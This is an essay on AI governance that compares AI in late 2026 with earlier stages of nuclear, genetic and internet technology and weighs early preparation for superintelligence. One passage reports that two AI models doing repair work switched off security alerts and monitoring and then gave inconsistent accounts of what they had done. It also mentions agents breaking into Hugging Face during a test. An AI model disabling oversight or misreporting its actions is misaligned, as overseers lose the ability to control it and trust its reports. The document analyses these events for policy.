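Only a few companies can build the leading systems. Ferguson counted around five in the United States, plus Chinese competitors, and that is still about right. Private investment in AI is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI puts the 2025 total at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though it warns that the Chinese figure leaves out a lot of state funding.

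Openly released models, which anyone can download, are some way behind. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its main index. Xiaomi said its open model scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. The gap is hard to convert into months because Artificial Analysis had just changed its index, and earlier scores may not be comparable. But it matters for the count of builders, because few organisations can make the best model, while a great many can run a somewhat weaker one. Nuclear weapons in 1968 had no equivalent of this larger group.

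AI has still had no demonstration event, because the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did no large-scale damage.

Some binding rules now exist. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the European Union has postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

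The United States took a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. No court can enforce the accord, so it doesn't count as a binding rule.

The accord adds little to verification either. An outside auditor may reassure an American company's customers, but the Chinese government would have no particular reason to trust that auditor. The European Commission's power to test models is stronger but covers only companies that do business in Europe. No international body inspects AI development the way the IAEA inspects nuclear plants.

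### Comparing AI with five earlier dates

The table below compares these values with five dates from the history of nuclear technology, genetic engineering and the internet. The scoring is the author's own illustration, not an established method. A match means the earlier technology was at the same level on that date as AI is now.

| Indicator | AI, late 2026 | Nuclear, 1939 | Nuclear, 1946 | Nuclear, 1968 | Genetic engineering, 1975 | Internet, 1995 |
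|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since first mass product | Four | No product: no match | No product: no match | No consumer product: no match | No product: no match | Under one: match |
| Share of people using it | Over half | None: no match | None: no match | None: no match | None: no match | Under half: no match |
| Number of builders | A few | None: no match | One: no match | A few: match | A few: match | Many: no match |
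| Demonstrated harm | None | None: match | Proven: no match | Proven: no match | None: match | None: match |
| Binding rules in force | National or regional | None: no match | National: match | Treaties: no match | None: no match | Almost none: no match |
| Means of verification | No inspectors | No inspectors: match | No inspectors: match | Inspectors: no match | No inspectors: match | No inspectors: match |
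| **Matches** | | **2** | **2** | **1** | **3** | **3** |

Genetic engineering in 1975 and the internet in 1995 tie for the closest stage to AI in late 2026, with three matches each. Like AI, both had no inspectors and no undisputed disaster. Genetic engineering also resembles AI because only a few groups could do the most advanced work, so it is the more useful comparison for someone who wants AI developers to agree on a pause. The internet's third match is that the public had recently started using it, which makes it more useful for working out who should pay when a chatbot harms a customer.

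At each of the five dates, most people did not use the technology. So all five comparisons probably make AI look easier to control than it is, because far more people and businesses would now notice if a government restricted it.

The tie also depends on which indicators are included. A seventh indicator, for whether private companies own the leading versions, would put the internet ahead with four matches, since private carriers took over its main lines in 1995. An indicator for rivalry between two great powers would instead add a match for nuclear weapons in 1946 and 1968.

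Moving the dates slightly also changes the scores. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health made its guidelines a condition of funding, so genetic engineering in that year would match AI on binding rules as well and score four. The internet in 1999 would also score four, because Congress had passed several laws about it by then.

A simple count also gives every indicator equal weight, though the indicators rarely matter equally to a real decision. A diplomat drafting a treaty needs to know how many builders must sign it and whether anyone can check on them. The share of adults who use chatbots matters much less to her, unless voters would object to the treaty.

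### Counting again for superintelligence

Endpoint matching replaces AI's present values with those people expect superintelligence to have. Suppose superintelligence arrives more than five years after ChatGPT's release, when most adults still use AI. Suppose also that one company or country builds it first, and that its power to do harm is as obvious as the atomic bomb's was after Hiroshima.

This section holds the last two indicators at their present levels because people make these comparisons to decide what rules and inspections to create, and forecasting those rules first would assume the answer.

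| Stage | Matches with AI in late 2026 | Matches with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1939 | 2 | 1 |
| Nuclear, 1946 | 2 | 4 |
| Nuclear, 1968 | 1 | 1 |
| Genetic engineering, 1975 | 3 | 1 |
| Internet, 1995 | 3 | 1 |

AI now most closely resembles nuclear technology in 1946, when one country had a weapon of proven power, a national law controlled it, and no inspectors existed.

If a few companies or countries reach superintelligence at about the same time, rather than just one, 1946 still leads with three matches. 1975 becomes nearest again only if nobody has yet seen undisputed harm either. That combination is quite possible, since superintelligence could be very dangerous without having done anything terrible yet.

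If governments have agreed on a treaty and hired inspectors by the time superintelligence arrives, the nearest stage will be 1968, whether there is one builder or a few. The choice between 1946 and 1968 therefore depends largely on what governments do beforehand.

### Why AI has no single equivalent year

Each indicator points to a different year. AI is now four years past its first mass product, as the internet was in 1999, but the internet didn't reach AI's current share of users until about 2002.

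No single year in nuclear history matches AI today either. AI has several builders, which was true of the bomb only after the Soviet test of August 1949, but it has had no event comparable to Hiroshima, which happened in August 1945. A claim that AI is "in its 1946" or "in its 1995" can be checked only if it specifies an indicator.

The comparison also has to give a date for AI. OpenAI said ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. A year earlier, ChatGPT had about 800 million, according to a list of OpenAI's announcements in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

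Changes like these can alter which stage is nearest. In the first quarter of 2025, 48% of working-age American adults used generative AI, so AI would also have matched the internet of 1995 on users. With four matches, the internet of 1995 would have been the single nearest stage. It lost the match on users the next quarter, when AI use passed 50%, and will lose another at the end of November 2027, when ChatGPT becomes more than five years old. If nothing else changes, genetic engineering in 1975 will then be the single nearest stage.

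The cut-offs at half of adults and five years are arbitrary, and other choices would move these dates. Changes in measurement can also look like changes in AI. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI in any part of their work. It had previously asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. Reported use jumped, but Willison marks the figures from before and after the change as not comparable.

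Placing AI at a past stage can still be useful if the comparison includes the indicator and the date. For example, others can check the claim that in December 2026 AI had about as few leading builders as genetic engineering had in 1975, and they can repeat the comparison a year later.

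## Whether to match AI's present maturity or its expected endpoint

By a simple count, AI in late 2026 is closest to genetic engineering in 1975 and the internet in 1995, while superintelligence built by a single company or country would be closest to nuclear weapons in 1946. A government that bases its comparison on AI's present stage will write rules for laboratories and products, while one that bases it on the expected endpoint will want an international authority. Few governments have the time and political support to pursue both well.

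### The case for matching AI's present maturity

Philosophers were arguing about this choice long before ChatGPT. Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) criticised how people discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement. They would start by saying that if doctors could one day defeat ageing, withholding the cure might amount to murder. By the end of the argument, they had dropped the "if" and treated anyone who doubted the research as already complicit in murder. Nordmann objected that this treats a remote possibility as a forecast. He also thought it wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce, while technologies that are already changing the world get too little of it.

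We can now check one of Nordmann's examples. In 2002 paralysed patients could use a brain-computer interface to spell at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could manage 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that progress at this rate might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from picking out letters to anything like speech. By 2023 implants could turn a patient's attempts to speak into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, up to half the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop was too optimistic about the date but closer to the truth than Nordmann.

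Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. He thought this turned ignorance into a reason for concern. He preferred the response to global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. By that standard, the case for preparing for advanced AI is much better than it was in 2007, because researchers now measure rapid progress on many tasks. But a trend in test results doesn't prove that superintelligence will follow, and the evidence for it is still weaker than the evidence for global warming, though stronger than the evidence for immortality.

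Defenders of speculation replied that attention should go wherever it does the most good, which may be to an unlikely disaster if it is bad enough. In *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, Grunwald accepts speculation if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he doesn't count it as applied ethics. On that view, a scenario about superintelligence can help a government decide what to investigate, but the government needs better evidence before it restricts anyone.

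Whether speculation crowds out present problems also depends on who is speculating. A diplomat who works on an AI treaty isn't neglecting chatbots in schools, because they aren't part of her job. The risk is greater in a legislature, which may pass only one or two important AI laws in several years.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a similar case in their AI Frontiers article. They call superintelligence "ambiguous and unproven" and argue that any effort spent on an "IAEA for AI" takes away from more practical solutions. They would rather upgrade the institutions that already govern nearly everything people might use AI for, from consumer products to bank loans to weapons testing. One of their models is the International Civil Aviation Organization. But governments signed its founding treaty in 1944, when most people had never been on a plane, so it is also an example of planning ahead.

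*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest defence of starting from the present. They expect companies to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, such as watching citizens or exploiting workers. Measures against superintelligence tend to put AI under the control of a few organisations, which makes those abuses easier.

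They therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. They reject policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that such policies can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most, because openly released models are only months behind the best ones. They would use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

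The incidents of 2026 count against part of this view. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so nobody had yet trusted them with important work. In October, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), two OpenAI models that were helping to repair systems wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring, then gave answers that didn't match what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people noticed and can now fix the problem, as normally happens in engineering, and that reply is fair as long as people keep noticing.

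Governments don't reliably use the tools they have for dealing with today's AI, even though present-day rules should be easier to pass because they address harms that voters can see. Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and they find the US government's record underwhelming. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support.

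### The case for matching the expected endpoint

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took the opposite view early on, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They thought it was already time to plan how to govern such systems. They suggested an agency like the IAEA, as AI Business reported in *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*.

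The main argument for starting early is that an agency takes years to build and is of little use if work on it begins only when the danger arrives. By then, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts, many businesses will depend on the technology and resist new limits. Governments had the chance to strengthen nuclear rules after each failure, but they may not get another chance if people lose control of a superintelligence.

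Altman and Brockman, two of the statement's three authors, went further in an essay published on 30 November 2026 and described in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, though society could relax these limits as safety measures improve. Their reason is that even a system that shares human goals perfectly could slip out of human control if nobody understood it. They also want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they hope AI laboratories will agree on the limits among themselves.

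Altman had already told the United Nations Security Council in September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). In October he described three possible outcomes to his staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, and The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* summarises them. In the first, an international agency inspects and audits the leading laboratories. In the second, the laboratories pool their research in one international consortium, an idea Altman named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In the third, one company pulls so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

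All three have counterparts in nuclear history: the IAEA of 1957, the international authority proposed in 1946 and the American monopoly of 1945. Altman reportedly prefers the first and called the third terrible. But he told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

Outsiders have reason to be wary of these statements, because a company may prefer to discuss the dangers of its future systems rather than its present ones, and strict rules could keep smaller rivals out. But a limit on intelligence would also restrict OpenAI's own products, and the company says its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Outsiders can reasonably take the warnings seriously without letting the companies write the rules.

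The warnings also show how uncertain the endpoint is. In 2023 Altman and Brockman wanted an inspectorate, and by 2026 they also wanted a cap on intelligence. An agency built to the 2023 design might be able to enforce such a cap, but it would need new powers and different experts. A government should expect to redesign any agency it builds, given that people who run a leading laboratory changed their minds this much in three and a half years.

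AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. It predicts transformative AI within two to ten years and denies that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. If that is right, governments would have little time to adapt after first seeing what such AI could do.

### How long rules take, and when governments might need them

Earlier cases give a rough idea of how early governments would have to start. The table shows the time from the first serious proposal or negotiation to the date the rule or institution took effect. The last row covers a recent AI law, and its end date is when the European Union plans to apply the postponed rules on high-risk uses.

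| Rule or institution | Work began | Took effect | Lead time | Ready if work began in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidelines on genetic engineering | July 1974 | June 1976 | About 2 years | Late 2028 |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | About 3½ years | Mid-2030 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | March 1970 | About 5 years | Late 2031 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk rules | April 2021 | December 2027 (planned) | Over 6½ years | Mid-2033 |

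These lead times are probably too short to plan by. They include only efforts that succeeded, so they leave out the 1946 plan, which never took effect. They also depend on when the counting starts. The IAEA took three and a half years to establish from Eisenhower's speech, but eleven from the first United Nations talks on atomic energy. And a treaty can take effect before it achieves much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 without France, China, India or Israel.

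Companies can move faster. Huxiu reports that on 19 October 2026 Anthropic promised a policy framework for the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, less than three months later. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also expected to launch a standards body by early 2027. Unlike one company's framework, a joint body requires the companies to agree, and the three were still arguing over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

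Forecasts of advanced AI cover a much wider range than these lead times. At the early end, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project suggest in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that an automated coder (AI that could take over the programming at an AI company) could arrive around 2028. At the late end, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) has a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100.

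If governments need rules by 2028, they have barely enough time even for something as quick as the genetic engineering guidelines. With a deadline of 2050, they could start work on a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the early 2040s and still finish in time.

The two forecasts are about different things, though, so they don't contradict each other. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could write excellent software long before it could do that. Which date matters depends on the danger. A wave of automated cyberattacks requires little more than an automated coder, while replacing most office workers requires something closer to the panel's definition. Anyone who says that governments have until 2050, or only two years, should specify which danger they mean.

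### When it is worth preparing early

The disagreement is easier to assess as a calculation. A government should prepare now if p × h is greater than c, where p is the chance that the dangerous endpoint arrives within the lead time, h is the loss from being unprepared for it, and c is the loss from preparing needlessly.

In "within the lead time", the lead time has to start when people who wait would begin work. Suppose a treaty takes five years. If diplomats start now, it will be ready at the end of 2031, too late if AI becomes dangerous in 2029. If they wait until the end of 2031 to start, it will be ready at the end of 2036. Starting now helps only if AI becomes dangerous between those two dates, so p is the chance that it does.

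Suppose also, for illustration, that a needless treaty would cost $5 billion (c) and being unprepared would cost $100 billion (h). Someone who puts p at 20% expects to lose $20 billion by waiting, so she should start now. Someone who puts it at 2% expects to lose only $2 billion and should wait. They disagree because their estimates fall on either side of the break-even point, c divided by h, which is 5%. If being unprepared would cost $1 trillion, even the second person should start now, because 2% of that is $20 billion.

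People who accept a median date of 2050 for general AI can't dismiss early preparation without looking at the costs, because preparing early may still be worthwhile. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave that median date and an 80% chance that general AI would arrive before 2100, which together make the chance by 2050 about 40%. If that 40% is spread evenly over the 24 years from 2027, the chance of arrival in the five years from 2032 to 2036 is about 8%, above the break-even point of 5%. An even spread probably puts too much of the chance in the early years, and if the true figure were half as large, waiting would be the better choice under the rule.

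Very short forecasts weaken the case for a treaty. Someone who is sure that dangerous AI will arrive by 2029 gets no benefit from a treaty that will be ready in 2031. She should work on something faster, such as laboratory rules or an agreement among a few companies. The case for starting on a five-year treaty now is strongest if the danger is five to ten years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards. AI risk has no comparable record and no exact model, so people's estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. No one can be sure that a policy will reduce the loss either, since restricting AI might make some disasters worse.

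Nobody knows p to within a few percentage points, but a government that waits is also taking a risk. It would be sensible to ask how low p has to be for that risk to be worth taking, and the formula can be used to calculate this without a precise estimate of p.

Some preparations take so few resources that they are worth making at almost any value of p. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies. Their examples include early warning systems, compulsory accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical experts in government. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that some steps would be useful whether the world ends up with non-proliferation, strict inspections or an international monopoly. Some of these steps also reduce the time needed to put later measures in place, as the IAEA's existing inspectors did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

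The formula assumes that preparation works. If the treaty had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the loss, the expected benefit would be $2 billion even with p at 20%, less than the treaty cost. This is a problem for advocates of international ownership, since the 1946 plan probably had little chance from the start.

It also leaves out the damage a rule can do after its repeal. Vermeer describes how the US government restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades, fearing that foreigners would use it to hide their communications. The government lifted most of the restrictions in the years after 1996, but by then engineers had written technical standards that allowed weak, "export-grade" encryption, and some of the resulting security flaws lasted for years. In 2023 researchers found flaws in a radio standard used by public safety organisations, partly caused by the old practice.

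Rules for AI could last in a similar way. A licensing system whose requirements only a few companies could meet would make those companies richer and better able to defend it. But the effects of delaying regulation can be just as hard to reverse, because businesses build on whatever the law allows in the meantime. The risk that early rules will become entrenched is a reason to give them an expiry date or a compulsory review, so that someone has to justify them again.

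### Choosing the stage by the decision

A government could choose a historical comparison that matches AI's present maturity when it writes rules for products, and one that matches AI's expected endpoint when it designs institutions that take a long time to set up. Altman and his co-authors at OpenAI did something like this in 2023, when they compared the risks of the AI systems of the time with those of other internet technologies and compared only superintelligence with nuclear technology.

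This makes sense because some rules take longer to make than others. If clear signs of danger appear three years ahead, a government can wait for them before starting on laboratory guidelines that take two years, but not before starting on a treaty that takes five.

Some decisions, however, affect both today's AI and tomorrow's. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models to keep a few companies from gaining too much power. They admit that open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a government that allows a release for today's purposes also allows it for later ones.

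The division also suits AI companies. They can accept strict rules for superintelligence while they sell today's systems under light ones, then describe each new model as one of today's systems. To prevent that, a government would have to say in advance which capabilities would bring a model under the strict rules.

### Making rules depend on how AI develops

Vermeer avoids choosing an endpoint by matching a different precedent to each way AI might turn out. The nuclear model, for example, applies if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and possible to monitor. He wants policymakers to follow AI's development and apply whichever lessons fit, so they don't have to forecast anything and can change their minds.

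Governments may still act too late. Vermeer doubts that speculative or ambiguous risks can produce enough agreement for strong international rules. He thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without such agreement, though a serious incident might change that. So governments might adopt the nuclear model only after a disaster, and would then need several more years to build the agency it requires. They could build the agency in advance and activate its powers later, but that would mean preparing for AI's expected endpoint rather than matching its present maturity.

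People would also argue over whether the conditions had been met. Vermeer's scenarios depend on whether the risks of AI are "serious" or "minimal", which people disagree about. Altman and Brockman propose something more measurable. According to NDTV Profit, they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which is lower the better a language model predicts text.

A number is harder to dispute than a word like "serious", but perplexity measures danger only indirectly. Giving a model tools or training it to carry out long tasks can make it much more capable without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Altman and Brockman would use other tests as well, which should help. Deciding who does the measuring is a larger problem. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. A conditional rule would therefore need outside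 testers with access to every leading laboratory before any company reached the threshold.

### Comparing whole paths

The third approach is to compare AI with the whole history of a technology rather than one moment in it. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, tried a version of this in a workshop that combined history with backcasting, which means imagining a future and working backwards to the steps that could lead to it. A participant who imagines a working AI treaty has to explain where its inspectors came from, and history can show whether that explanation is realistic.

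Lempert and colleagues think the combination is promising but call the workshop an initial exploration. They recommend that future participants write their own scenarios, with more detail and data, and that organisers design the workshops to test whether the history helps. Nobody has run that test yet, so it is unknown whether studying a whole path leads to better plans than studying one stage.

Whole paths also differ between technologies. Nuclear rules began weak and grew stricter, the opposite of what happened with genetic engineering. American internet law changed little in thirty years, even though opinion of internet companies changed a great deal. Three paths are too few to show which is normal, and a reader can still choose the one that supports the policy she already wanted.

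A technology's whole path is more useful for checking a proposal than for producing one. For example, someone who wants to copy the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI should be able to say what would replace the inspectors the IAEA had by then employed for a decade.
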